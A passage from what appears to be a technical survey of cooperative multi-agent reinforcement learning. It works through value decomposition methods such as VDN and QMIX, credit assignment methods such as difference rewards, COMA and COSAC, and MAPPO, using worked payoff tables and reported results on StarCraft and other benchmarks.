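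$$\text{rewards: } \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 8 \end{pmatrix} \qquad\qquad \text{best additive fit: } \begin{pmatrix} -1.5 & 2.5 \\ 2.5 & 6.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

If all four joint actions are equally common in the data, the sum with the smallest squared error gives each cell its row average plus its column average minus the overall average. The row and column averages are both 0.5 for A and 4.5 for B, and the overall average is 2.5. The cell where both agents choose B therefore gets $4.5 + 4.5 - 2.5 = 6.5$. If the fit is split evenly between the agents, each agent's value is −0.75 for A and 3.25 for B.

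Both agents still prefer B, so a team trained with VDN receives the 8 if this table is the whole game. The underestimate matters when the team has to compare the table with something else. In a game that Rashid and colleagues designed, the first agent begins by choosing between this table and another in which every entry is 7. An additive fit estimates the value of this table at 6.5 and the other at 7, so the agent can be expected to choose the other table, and the team receives 7 instead of 8.

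Their experiment matches the calculation. VDN learned values of −1.87, 2.31, 2.33 and 6.51 for the risky table. It valued the first agent's opening moves at 6.94 for the sure 7 and 6.35 for the risky table, and the team earned 7. QMIX learned the risky table almost exactly, as 0, 1, 1 and 8. It valued the opening moves at 6.93 and 7.92, and the team earned 8. (The discount factor of 0.99 accounts for the small shortfalls from 7 and 8.) With a linear-mixing version of QMIX the team earned 7, while with a version that had nonlinear mixing but no access to the state it earned 8, so QMIX's advantage in this game comes from the nonlinear mixing.

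Rashid and colleagues had the agents in this experiment act at random throughout training to isolate what each method can represent. VDN would do better with ordinary exploration. If each agent plays B in a fraction $p$ of its visits to the risky table, the best additive fit for the cell where both play B is $2 + 12p - 6p^2$, which exceeds 7 once $p$ is above about 0.59. Agents that usually take their best-scored action play B far more often than that, so VDN should then learn to get the payoff of 8.

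### Where monotonic mixing fails

Changing one entry of the table, the 0, to a 2 puts it beyond QMIX as well:

$$\text{rewards: } \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 8 \end{pmatrix} \qquad\qquad \text{best monotonic fit: } \begin{pmatrix} 4/3 & 4/3 \\ 4/3 & 8 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first agent's better action now depends on what the second agent does. If the second plays A, the first should play A and earn 2 instead of 1. If the second plays B, the first should play B and earn 8 instead of 1. But the first agent has only one score for each action. If its score for A is at least as high as its score for B, monotonicity requires the top right value to be at least as high as the bottom right, but these are 1 and 8. If B scores at least as high as A, the bottom left value must be at least as high as the top left, but these are 1 and 2. Therefore, no monotonic function can match all four entries.

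QMIX nevertheless makes the right choice here. The best monotonic fit gets the 8 exactly and spreads the error over the other three cells. More serious trouble comes when a failed attempt at the best joint action is costly, as in a table from Son and colleagues:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 8 & -12 & -12 \\ -12 & 0 & 0 \\ -12 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

In their experiments, neither VDN nor QMIX found the joint action worth 8. Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues (2020), in *Weighted QMIX*, attribute QMIX's failure to its loss, which weights every joint action equally. They present a monotonic fit that replaces the 8 with −12 and matches every other entry, and conclude that even a perfectly optimized QMIX would choose a joint action worth 0.

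That claim does not hold for this table. Their fit has a squared error of $20^2 = 400$. A fit with 8 in the corner and −6 everywhere else is also monotonic, has an error of $8 \times 6^2 = 288$, and leads to the right choice. So when a trained QMIX misses the 8, its training has stopped at a fit that isn't the best available. The general claim does hold if the corner payoff is 6 instead of 8. The fit that leads to the right choice still has an error of 288, but a fit with −8.4 in the corner and in the four −12 cells, and the correct zeros elsewhere, has an error of about 259. The best monotonic fit then leads to the wrong choice, however much data or computing power the team has.

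### StarCraft, and why QMIX won there

Rashid and colleagues first tested QMIX in 2018, on six small battles from the video game StarCraft II. They later introduced a larger benchmark of 14 battles, the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC). Each agent controls one unit, sees only within a fixed radius and fights an army run by the game's built-in AI. The default team reward depends on damage dealt and enemies killed, with a bonus for winning, but researchers compare methods by how often the team wins.

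The 2020 results are median percentages of test battles won across training runs. The table lists seven of the 14 battles, and the last row gives the average for all 14.

| Battle | Independent Q-learning | VDN | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots against the same | 10 | 84 | 97 |
| 5 Marines against 6 | 49 | 70 | 70 |
| 20 Zerglings and 4 Banelings against the same | 99 | 94 | 85 |
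| 2 Colossi against 64 Zerglings | 7 | 21 | 58 |
| 27 Marines against 30 | 0 | 0 | 49 |
| Mixed force of 10 against 12 | 0 | 1 | 69 |
| 6 Zealots against 24 Zerglings | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average of all 14 battles | 31 | 53 | 65 |

COMA, the policy gradient method in the comparison, averaged 18%. QMIX's lead over VDN came mostly from a few hard battles, and both methods almost always lost three of the 14.

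QMIX can represent interactions that a sum can't, like the one in the two-by-two table, but this explains little of its advantage over VDN. Rashid and colleagues plotted the trained mixing functions and found them close to linear at nearly every step. They then replaced the mixing network with two linear layers and nothing nonlinear between them, which can compute only weighted sums. This version recovered most of QMIX's advantage, while a version with a single linear layer did worse on the two harder battles they tested. Both can represent exactly the same functions, but gradient descent fits the two-layer version faster. Access to the state also mattered, since VDN improved when they added a term that depended on the state, though it still fell short of QMIX.

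On SMAC, the team's value was therefore roughly a weighted sum of the agents' scores, with weights that depended on the situation. Results on SMAC provide little evidence about tasks where one agent's best action depends on what another is doing at the same moment.

### Repairs and their price

Several methods try to handle such tasks while still letting each agent choose alone. QTRAN, by Son and colleagues, learns an unrestricted estimate of the joint value alongside a VDN-style sum. Apart from an offset that doesn't depend on the actions, the sum only has to equal the joint value when each agent takes its highest-scoring action, and be at least as high as the joint value for every other joint action. In the table with the 8, each agent could score its first action at 4 and the others at 0. The sums are then 8 in the corner, 4 where the reward is −12, and 0 where it is 0. This satisfies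 the condition, and both agents choose their first action and earn the 8.

QTRAN enforces the IGM condition only through penalties in the loss, which are hard to optimize. In fairly easy SMAC battles, it barely beat independent Q-learning. Amato adds that some readers have taken the paper to prove that QTRAN can represent every value function that satisfies IGM, when it proves only that QTRAN itself satisfies IGM.

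Weighted QMIX keeps the monotonic mixing network but changes the loss so that errors on the most promising joint actions count more. Suppose the corner of the table is 6 and errors everywhere else count one tenth as much. The fit that leads to the right choice then has an error of 29, and the fit that leads to the zeros has an error of 93. Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues prove that with suitable weights, the fitted team value is always highest at the best joint action. But the method needs a second, unrestricted value network to identify the promising joint actions, and in practice it can only approximate the weights in the proof.

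QPLEX splits the team's value into the value of the situation and the *advantage* of the joint action, which is how far the action falls short of the best one. It requires monotonicity only for the advantages. In principle it can represent every value function that satisfies IGM, but its network is more complicated.

MAVEN addresses exploration instead. At the start of each episode, the agents receive a shared random signal that influences their scores, so the whole team can commit to trying one plan rather than experimenting separately. MAVEN improved results on some SMAC battles. Sharing the signal requires the agents to communicate once, at the first step, which strictly decentralized execution wouldn't allow.

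### Value decomposition in 2025 and 2026

Value decomposition is still widely used. *High-order Interactions Modeling for Interpretable Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (2025) calls it a dominant paradigm for centralized training with decentralized execution. *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) builds a communication method on VDN and QMIX. *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization* (2026) extends IGM to teams that must cope with a range of possible environments.

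Recent theory examines which joint actions agents settle on during training, rather than which team values the methods can represent. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that in the newer methods the loss depends on which joint action the agents currently prefer. They call a joint action a *stable point* if agents who prefer it still prefer it after the networks have fitted the resulting loss. QPLEX has several stable points that aren't optimal, so a team that starts near one of them stays there. With Weighted QMIX, even the best joint action isn't stable in some games. Weighted QMIX's optimality proof doesn't rule this out, because several joint actions can tie for the highest fitted team value, and the agents' own scores may then select one other than the best.

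They address this by fitting the values in several rounds. Each round counts only the gain over the joint action found in the previous round and sets any loss to zero. If the first round on the table with the 8 ends at one of the zeros, the table for the second round has 8 in the corner and 0 everywhere else. This table is monotonic, so the agents can find the corner. The method beat existing ones on SMAC and on predator-prey tasks that penalize hunting alone, but it has to repeat the fitting for each round.

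*Beyond Monotonicity* (Hu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) instead drops the restriction, letting the mixing weights take either sign and relying on training to align the agents' choices with the team's value. On a version of Son's table with 12 in the corner, this method recovered all nine entries and chose the 12, while standard QMIX estimated the corner at −12. It also beat QMIX, QPLEX and QTRAN on the three SMAC battles and three simulated football tasks in the comparison. In those larger tasks it had other advantages, including a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states and a different training target, so the gain doesn't all come from the freer mixing.

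Hu and colleagues offer a proof that the method works in one-step games. They argue that, with nearly greedy exploration, any perfect fit in which the agents' choices disagree with the team's value is an unstable saddle point, and training moves away from it. This can't be right as stated. The loss is a weighted sum of squares, so it is never negative, and a perfect fit has zero loss. Every perfect fit is therefore a minimum, with no downhill direction for gradient descent to follow. The experiments are still evidence that the restriction is less necessary than people had assumed, but why the agents' choices agree with the team's value without it remains unexplained.

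### What a decomposed agent maximizes

Designers discard the mixing network after training, so no part of the deployed team is built to estimate the team's return. Each agent chooses the action with the highest score, based only on its own history. Training shapes these scores so that when every agent maximizes its own, the team maximizes the learned $Q_{tot}$.

An agent's individual score need not be selfish. Rashid and colleagues describe a QMIX team of two Stalkers and three Zealots whose Zealots learned to block the enemy's Zealots while the Stalkers fired from a safe distance. A Zealot's score for blocking reflects what blocking does for the team, although the Zealot's network has no separate quantity for the team's result.

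In the table with 0, 1, 1 and 8, each VDN agent scores B exactly 4 above A, which is the estimated gain to the team if that agent switches from A to B. The true gain is 1 if the partner plays A and 7 if it plays B, so the estimate averages over the partner's behavior in the training data. A QMIX agent's scores contain less information, because only their order is reliable without the mixing network.

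Agents can satisfy IGM and still choose the wrong joint action if their estimate of the team's value is wrong. In the two-step game, VDN's agents satisfied IGM but took the guaranteed reward of 7 instead of the available 8, because the sum of their scores was wrong about the value of the actions that earn 8.

Changing such an agent's partner shows that the agent is not pursuing the team's reward. Two agents trained with QMIX on the table with 2, 1, 1 and 8 both learn to score B higher. Suppose one of them is then replaced with a partner that always plays A. An agent that knew this and aimed at the team's reward would switch to A and earn 2. The QMIX agent keeps playing B and earns 1, because its score for B does not depend on what the partner will do.

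## How can an agent be told what it contributed?

VDN and QMIX divide the team's value among the agents as a side effect of learning to predict it. Other methods estimate each agent's contribution directly, by comparing the reward the team received with the reward it would have received if that agent had acted differently and its teammates had acted the same. The latter reward is counterfactual, because the team never played that joint action, and these methods differ mainly in how they estimate it.

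### Difference rewards

Around 2000, David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer at NASA were studying large groups of programs in which each program learns to maximize a reward of its own. They wanted to know which individual rewards would make the whole group do well on a global measure. Wolpert and Tumer (2001), in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, recommend what later papers call difference rewards:

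$$D_i = R(s,\mathbf{a}) - R\big(s,(\mathbf{a}_{-i}, c_i)\big)$$

Here $\mathbf{a}_{-i}$ stands for the teammates' actions and $c_i$ is a fixed default action for agent $i$. When the default is to do nothing, $D_i$ is the difference between the team reward with the agent and without it. Wolpert and Tumer named this the Wonderful Life Utility, after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees a world where he was never born.

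An agent that raises its difference reward also raises the team reward. The second term doesn't contain $a_i$, so it cancels when we compare two of the agent's actions, $a_i$ and $a_i'$, with the teammates' actions fixed:

$$D_i(a_i') - D_i(a_i) = R\big(s,(\mathbf{a}_{-i},a_i')\big) - R\big(s,(\mathbf{a}_{-i},a_i)\big)$$

The subtraction also removes noise caused by teammates' choices. In the coin-flip game, where each agent picks +1 or −1 and the team reward is the sum, an agent with a default of −1 gets a difference reward of 2 for picking +1 and 0 for picking −1, whatever its teammates pick. The agent's choice also changes the shared reward by 2, but in a large team that change is hard to detect because the teammates' choices vary too.

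Some noise usually remains because an agent's credit still depends on what its teammates do. In the two-by-two table with rewards 0, 1, 1 and 8, an agent whose default action is A receives a credit of 1 for playing B if its teammate plays A, and 7 if its teammate plays B.

### Alignment and clarity

Wolpert and Tumer judge an agent's individual reward by two criteria. A reward is *factored* if, whenever the teammates' actions are held fixed, it ranks the agent's actions in the same order as the team reward does. It has high *learnability* if it depends much more on the agent's actions than on anyone else's. *Multi-Agent Reward Analysis for Learning in Noisy Domains* (Agogino and Tumer, 2005) made both criteria measurable. It defines the degree of factoredness as the share of possible changes to one agent's behavior that move its reward and the team's in the same direction. To measure learnability,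 it divides how much the reward changes when only this agent changes its behavior by how much it changes when all the other agents change theirs, then averages this ratio over many such changes.

The team reward is perfectly factored, but its learnability falls as the team grows. Wolpert and Tumer compare this reward to stock options, which give every employee a stake in the company's success but tend to work better in small companies, where employees can see how their work affects the share price. A difference reward is also perfectly factored and is usually much easier to learn from.

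*Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* (Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari, 2004) compared shared and difference rewards on a packing problem. Twenty agents each chose a bin for one item, and the group tried to use as few bins as possible without overfilling any. After 200 steps, agents that learned from the shared reward used 7.84 bins on average, while the same learners with difference rewards used 3.32.

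Agogino and Tumer trained 30 simulated rovers to spread out and observe points of interest. Only the closest observation of each point counted toward the team reward. When the points moved every episode, rovers trained on the shared reward performed poorly, and those trained on difference rewards did best.

These gains require a separate counterfactual for every agent. To compute them, the designer must either know the reward function or rerun a simulator for each agent. Wolpert and Lawson (2001), in *Designing Agent Collectives For Systems With Markovian Dynamics*, warn that these reruns may take too much computation to be practical, and work out shortcuts for systems with simple dynamics. In the rover task, computing one rover's difference reward requires the positions of all the others.

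The designer also has to choose the default action, which can't affect alignment but does affect the noise. Wolpert and Tumer tested three defaults in a game where players decide which nights of the week to visit a bar, and nobody enjoys a night that is too empty or too crowded. A default of staying home worked fairly well. A default of attending every night worked badly when the players attended only a few nights. The best default was to attend every night fractionally, in the average proportions, although no player could choose that action in the game.

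That default works well because it approximates the *aristocrat utility*, which subtracts the reward to expect if the agent drew its action again from its own policy:

$$AU_i = R(s,\mathbf{a}) - \sum_{a_i'} \pi_i(a_i'\mid h_i)\, R\big(s,(\mathbf{a}_{-i},a_i')\big)$$

Wolpert and Tumer show that, under some approximations, aristocrat utility is the least noisy of all difference rewards. It needs no default action, but it is circular because it depends on the agent's policy, which changes as the agent learns to maximize it.

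### When the effect comes later

A difference reward compares immediate rewards, but an action's main effect may come later. Suppose an agent can open a door at the first step, which earns nothing, and the team earns 8 at the second step if the door is open, whatever the agents do at that step. No action affects the reward at the step when it is taken, so the agent's difference rewards are zero at both steps and give it no reason to open the door.

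In *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients*, Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2020) replace the team return with the sum of an agent's difference rewards over the episode, and offer a proof that this leaves the expected gradient unchanged. The proof works for one-step games, but the door example shows that it fails for longer ones. There, the gradient of the team return favors opening the door, while the gradient of the summed difference rewards is zero. The proof wrongly assumes that the amounts subtracted at later steps are independent of the agent's present action, which influences the states that follow. The method still learned well in the two grid tasks they tried, so the error may do little harm when rewards follow quickly from actions.

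### COMA: comparing expected returns

Counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients, or COMA, solves the door problem by comparing expected returns instead of immediate rewards. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, train a centralized critic to estimate $Q(s,\mathbf{a})$, the team return to expect after joint action $\mathbf{a}$ in state $s$. Each agent's actor then learns from a counterfactual advantage:

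$$A_i(s,\mathbf{a}) = Q(s,\mathbf{a}) - \sum_{a_i'} \pi_i(a_i'\mid h_i)\, Q\big(s,(\mathbf{a}_{-i},a_i')\big)$$

The sum is the *counterfactual baseline*. It has the same form as the average in the aristocrat utility, but uses the expected return instead of the reward.

COMA's critic computes all the values needed for one agent's baseline in a single pass. It takes the state, the agent's current observation and the teammates' actions as inputs, and has one output for each action the agent could take. For eight agents with ten actions each, a network with an output for every joint action would need $10^8$ outputs, while COMA's critic needs ten. But it still has to give sensible values for every combination of teammates' actions it might receive.

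Suppose the table with rewards 0, 1, 1 and 8 is a one-step game with an exact critic, and both agents choose A or B with equal probability. The average reward is 2.5. The ordinary advantage is the reward minus this average, so when agent 1 plays B and its teammate plays A, the advantage is $1 - 2.5 = -1.5$. Agent 1 becomes less likely to play B, although B was the better reply to A. COMA's baseline is instead the average of the rewards agent 1 could have earned while its teammate played A, which are 0 and 1. The baseline is therefore 0.5, and the advantage is $1 - 0.5 = +0.5$.

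| Agent 1 | Teammate | Team reward | Ordinary advantage | COMA advantage for agent 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0 | −2.5 | −0.5 |
| A | B | 1 | −1.5 | −3.5 |
| B | A | 1 | −1.5 | +0.5 |
| B | B | 8 | +5.5 | +3.5 |

With COMA, all four outcomes move agent 1 toward B, whereas with the ordinary advantage one of them moves it away. The average update is the same under both methods, because the advantage averages +2 for B and −2 for A. But COMA reduces the variance of the update to agent 1's log-odds of playing B from 1.56 to 0.56.

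### Why the average push stays the same

The averages agree in every game, for the same reason that teammates' noise cancels out in plain REINFORCE. Once the state, the histories and the teammates' actions are fixed, agent $i$'s baseline is a constant $b$, and its expected contribution to the update is

$$-\sum_{a_i} \pi_i(a_i\mid h_i)\,\nabla \log \pi_i(a_i\mid h_i)\, b \;=\; -b\,\nabla \sum_{a_i} \pi_i(a_i\mid h_i) \;=\; -b\,\nabla 1 \;=\; 0$$

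This also removes the circularity of the aristocrat utility. The baseline still shifts as the policy changes, but its average contribution is zero for every policy. This holds only if the teammates choose their actions without seeing agent $i$'s. If they could see it, fixing their actions would change the probabilities of $a_i$, and the average would no longer be zero.

The remaining term is the ordinary policy gradient for the joint policy, with the critic's estimate in place of the sampled return. Foerster and colleagues use this to prove that, under certain assumptions, the gradient of team return comes arbitrarily close to zero as training continues, with probability 1. They describe this as convergence to a locally optimal policy, which is slightly too strong because the gradient is also zero at a saddle point.

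The lemma assumes that the policies are differentiable, that the critic's functional form matches the actors' in a particular way, and that the critic learns from complete returns and adapts much faster than the actors. The critic in the experiments doesn't meet all these conditions, because it is a general-purpose network that learns partly from its own predictions. It also receives the true state without the agents' histories, which Amato warns is a source of bias. Errors in $Q(s,\mathbf{a})$, the value of the action the agent took, don't average out the way errors in the baseline do.

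### COMA in StarCraft and afterwards

Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on small battles in the original StarCraft, before the SMAC benchmark existed. They couldn't reset the game to an arbitrary state and replay it to compute difference rewards, so it was a natural choice for testing a learned critic. Each agent controlled one unit, saw only as far as a ranged unit can shoot, and couldn't tell a dead enemy from one out of sight. They also removed a command that moves a unit into range and attacks. In battles between teams of five Marines, a simple script that runs into range and shoots one enemy at a time won 98% with a full view, but only 66% with the limited view.

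All agents received the same reward, which was the damage the team dealt minus half the damage it took, plus bonuses for kills and for winning. The experiment compared COMA with simpler versions, including some in which each agent's critic saw only that agent's history, one whose centralized critic estimated only the value of the state, and one whose centralized critic used $Q - V$, the ordinary advantage. The table gives the mean percentage of battles each method won over 35 training runs.

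| Battle (equal forces) | Script | Better of two independent critics | Central critic, state value | Central critic, $Q - V$ | COMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Marines | 35 | 56 | 83 | 83 | 87 |
| 5 Marines | 66 | 63 | 67 | 71 | 81 |
| 5 Wraiths | 70 | 57 | 65 | 76 | 82 |
| 2 Dragoons and 3 Zealots | 63 | 27 | 36 | 39 | 47 |

COMA had the highest average win rate of the trained methods in all four battles. Its counterfactual baseline added 4 to 10 percentage points over $Q - V$, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap in every battle except the one with Wraiths. In the mixed battle, COMA won less often than the script.

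COMA did much worse in later comparisons. In the SMAC comparison with QMIX, it won less often than even independent Q-learning. Castellini and colleagues had predators pursue a randomly moving prey on a 10-by-10 grid. With five or eight predators, COMA scored below independent agents that used plain REINFORCE.

Castellini and colleagues attribute COMA's weaker results to its critic. In the larger predator teams, the critic seemed to settle early on accurate values for a poor joint policy, which gave the actors little signal to change it. COMA's baseline also depends on values for actions that the agents rarely take, and the critic has little data on those. A version of their own method that learns a model of the immediate reward did better than COMA. Such a model is easier to learn than a critic because the rewards don't change as the policies do. But they tuned every method's learning rates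 on teams of three, so COMA might have done better in larger teams with different rates.

### Dropping rewards and dividing them

Sometimes the team reward is a sum of rewards that each depend on one agent's situation. Le and Ta (2026), in *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs*, use this structure to reduce noise without counterfactuals. If agent 1's action can't affect agent 2 for two steps, agent 1's update for that action can leave out agent 2's rewards until then. They prove that leaving out these rewards doesn't change the gradient of team return. Their bound on the number of samples needed is lower when agents take longer to affect one another, and equals the ordinary bound when every agent affects every other immediately.

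The *Shapley value*, from cooperative game theory, divides the whole reward instead. An agent's Shapley value is the average change in the team's reward when that agent joins, taken over all the orders in which the agents could join one at a time. In the table with rewards 0, 1, 1 and 8, if playing A counts as absent and playing B as present, each agent adds 1 if it joins first and 7 if it joins second. When both play B, each therefore gets 4, and the shares add up to 8. Their difference rewards would be 7 each, or 14 in total.

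Shapley values add up to the team reward, but they can still give an agent the wrong incentive. Suppose the team earns 0 if both agents stay out, −12 if one goes in alone and −2 if both go in. When agent 2 goes in, agent 1 should follow, because that raises the reward from −12 to −2. But agent 1's Shapley value for going in is the average of −12 and +10, which is −1, and its value for staying out is 0. An agent that maximized its Shapley value would stay out, so the Shapley value isn't factored.

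Calculating Shapley values exactly also requires the reward for every subset of agents, or 1,024 subsets for a team of ten. *COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent work uses Shapley values both to train teams of language models and to explain outcomes afterwards. It also reports that the training methods need more computation per step than simpler ones.

### COSAC: credit for agents that act in turn

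Deshmukh and colleagues propose COSAC for teams whose members act in a fixed order and see what earlier members did. COMA's comparison can be badly wrong for such a team. Suppose one agent writes a plan, another writes a program from it, and the reward depends only on whether the program passes its tests. COMA holds the program fixed when it varies the plan, so the test results don't change and the planner's credit is always zero.

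COSAC holds only the earlier actions fixed and lets the later agents respond. The credit for agent $k$ is the change in the expected reward once its action is known:

$$A_k = \mathbb{E}[R \mid a_1,\dots,a_k] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid a_1,\dots,a_{k-1}]$$

A plan that makes a correct program more likely now earns positive credit. The agents' credits sum to the expected reward for what the team did, minus the team's average reward.

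Estimating these expectations directly would require many extra runs. COSAC uses a fitted model of the reward instead of a critic, in four steps:

1. The team makes a batch of attempts, each of which earns one reward.
2. A linear regression fits the reward as a sum of terms, one for each agent's action. This is the same assumption that VDN makes, applied to the reward instead of the value.
3. For each agent in each attempt, the later agents act again several times, some with the agent's actual action and some with a redrawn one. The fitted model scores these imagined continuations, so they need no further rewards from the environment.
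4. The agents update in the order in which they act.

With this order, the later agents haven't changed when agent $k$ updates, so the sampled continuations still match their behavior. The earlier agents have changed, so agent $k$ follows the gradient of a slightly outdated objective, in which the earlier agents still act as they did in the batch.

The error in the credit comes from bias and variance. The bias is zero if the fitted reward model is exact. Otherwise, it depends on how much the model's error varies with the agent's action and how strongly that action changes what later agents do. The bound on the variance has two parts. The part due to noisy rewards grows in proportion to $1+m$, where $m$ is the number of later agents, and the part due to sampling grows with $m^2/L$, where $L$ is the number of continuations. This bound assumes fresh samples for every comparison, but the actual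 algorithm reuses some of them.

In a simulated game with a known reward, Deshmukh and colleagues could compare COSAC's credits with the exact ones. They also tested MA-GRPO, which gives every agent the same signal based on the team's reward. With 16 agents, COSAC's mean squared error was about 30 times smaller than MA-GRPO's. COSAC's advantage in learning was smaller. With ten agents, it had 18% lower *regret*, which measures how far the team's reward falls short of the best possible during training. With two agents, MA-GRPO did slightly better.

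The additive model sums separate terms, so it cannot represent the reward in a game where two agents earn +1 if their numbers are both odd or both even, and −1 otherwise. In this game, COSAC's regret with the additive model was 0.144, worse than MA-GRPO's 0.104. COSAC's regret fell to 0.084 when the researchers added a term for every pair of actions. The number of such terms grows quickly if larger groups interact.

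COSAC was also used to train small language models. In one experiment, four agents answered science questions in turn and earned a reward for agreeing on the correct answer. COSAC's regret was 17% lower than that of the best alternative without a critic. In the programming experiment, a planner, an implementer, a reviewer and a finalizer worked in sequence. To fit the reward model to free text, COSAC grouped similar outputs and treated each group as one action. Its regret was 61% lower than MA-GRPO's over ten tasks, but the statistical evidence was borderline ($p = 0.051$) and one task accounted for 81% of the gain. Without that task, the reduction was 24%. The two methods reached the same final reward in 22 of 30 paired runs, so the programming results are mainly evidence of faster learning.

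### A clearer signal for the same objective

Difference rewards give each agent its own reward to maximize, but in a one-step game they have the same equilibria as the shared team reward, including the poor ones. When one agent alone changes its action, its difference reward changes by the same amount as the team reward, so a joint policy is an equilibrium under difference rewards exactly when it is an equilibrium of the team game.

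COMA can't avoid them either, because it follows the same expected gradient. The three-by-three table with 8 in the corner, −12 in the rest of the first row and column, and zeros elsewhere shows this. If both agents choose evenly among their three actions, the first action earns −5.33 on average and each of the others earns −4. Even with a perfect critic, the first action's average COMA advantage is −0.89, so training moves both agents away from the 8. They would move toward it only if both already chose the first action more than three eighths of the time.

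Better credit assignment doesn't prevent laziness, such as when the weaker soccer player stops shooting. An accurate critic assigns a higher value to passing to the better scorer than to the weaker player's own shot, so COMA discourages the shot, with less noise than plain policy gradient.

COMA uses the comparison only to adjust the actor's weights, and the trained agent never receives it. The actor has the same inputs as one trained with plain policy gradient, and the method doesn't require it to estimate its own contribution.

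## Why does MAPPO work without separating contributions?

MAPPO trains every agent on how much better or worse the team did than a critic predicted, without estimating each agent's contribution. It still matched or beat QMIX in most of the tests that made it popular in 2021. It did so in large part because it averages over a lot of data, usually with one network for all the agents, and keeps each policy change small, but some of the tests were also easier than they looked.

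### PPO's clipped objective

MAPPO is a team version of proximal policy optimization (PPO), which John Schulman and colleagues introduced for single agents in 2017. Plain policy gradient takes one step from each batch of episodes and then discards the batch. PPO makes several passes over the same batch, so it needs fewer episodes, but the repeated updates could move the policy far from the one that produced them. PPO therefore limits how much changing the probability of any one action can improve the training objective.

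Let $\rho$ be the action's new probability divided by its old one, and let $A$ be its estimated advantage. PPO adjusts the policy to increase the average, over the batch, of

$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big), \qquad \rho = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid h)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid h)}$$

The clip function moves $\rho$ to the nearest value between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.2 and the action's old probability was 0.5. If the advantage is positive, the objective rises until the probability reaches 0.6 and is flat after that, so the gradient no longer pushes the probability up. If the advantage is negative, the gradient stops pushing it down at 0.4. The minimum keeps the gradient active when a probability has moved the wrong way. For example, if an action with a negative advantage has risen to 0.7, the gradient still pushes its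 probability down. A ratio can still leave the range, because updates for other actions change the same weights.

The advantage usually comes from generalized advantage estimation, which adds up the critic's errors over the following steps:

$$A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V_{t+1} - V_t$$

Here $V_t$ is the critic's estimate of the return from step $t$. If $\lambda = 1$, the later estimates cancel, leaving the observed return minus $V_t$. A smaller $\lambda$ relies more on the critic, which reduces noise but lets the critic's errors bias the update.

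### One signal for the whole team

In both MAPPO (multi-agent PPO) and IPPO (independent PPO), every agent runs this update on the team reward. IPPO's critic takes only the agent's own observations as input, while MAPPO's critic also takes global information. Neither critic receives the joint action, so neither can estimate the reward the team would have received if one agent had acted differently.

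If MAPPO's critic takes only the state as input, all the agents get the same advantage. Suppose both agents choose A and B with equal probability in the table with rewards 0, 1, 1 and 8, and agent 1 plays B while agent 2 plays A. Both get an advantage of −1.5, whereas COMA would give +0.5 to agent 1 and −3.5 to agent 2.

MAPPO's critic does estimate the team return, but the deployed agents don't use it.

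### The 2021 study

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) tested the common belief that PPO needs too much data to compete in multi-agent problems. They tuned MAPPO, IPPO and QMIX with equally large searches over settings, and trained each method on 23 SMAC battles for up to 10 million steps. The table gives the median win rate over six training runs for six of the harder battles.

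| Battle | MAPPO | IPPO | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 Hydralisks against 8 Zealots (6h_vs_8z) | 88.3 | 84.4 | 9.4 |
| 27 Marines against 30 (27m_vs_30m) | 93.8 | 69.5 | 39.1 |
| 6 Zealots against 24 Zerglings (corridor) | 100.0 | 98.4 | 84.4 |
| 5 Marines against 6 (5m_vs_6m) | 89.1 | 87.5 | 75.8 |
| Mixed force of 10 against 12 (MMM2) | 90.6 | 86.7 | 87.5 |
| 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots against 3 and 6 (3s5z_vs_3s6z) | 84.4 | 82.8 | 82.8 |

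In the other 17 battles, MAPPO's median win rate was at least 96.9% and QMIX's was at least 85.9%. The largest gap between them in these battles was 14 percentage points, in a battle between teams of 25 Marines. Some of the medians don't reflect failed runs. On 6h_vs_8z, for example, IPPO's win rate had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points. QMIX won 84.4% on the corridor map, compared with 1% in its own designers' 2020 results, so the training setup can matter as much as the choice of method.

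The gap was larger in Google Research Football, a simulated football game. With three attackers against one defender and a goalkeeper, MAPPO scored in 88.0% of attempts and QMIX in 8.1%. Across all six scenarios, MAPPO's success rate ranged from 66% to 95%, while QMIX's never exceeded 16.1%. Every player sees the full state in these scenarios, so MAPPO and IPPO are the same method. The result is evidence that PPO can do well on an undivided reward, but it doesn't show whether a centralized critic helps.

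In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints. MAPPO's critic also saw the player's own cards. With two players, IPPO averaged 24.00 points out of 25 and MAPPO 23.89. The order reversed in larger groups. In the five-player game, MAPPO averaged 23.04 and IPPO 20.75, while VDN averaged 21.28 in an earlier study. These averages come from as few as three training runs.

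### Averaging out the noise

Teammates' choices add noise to the shared signal, but the noise averages out to zero, so enough data can overcome it. Yu and colleagues found that MAPPO usually had a critical batch size. It performed poorly below that size, and going far above it mainly wasted data. Using the whole batch for each gradient step gave the best result on 22 of the 23 SMAC maps, while splitting it into four made MAPPO fail on every map they selected for the comparison.

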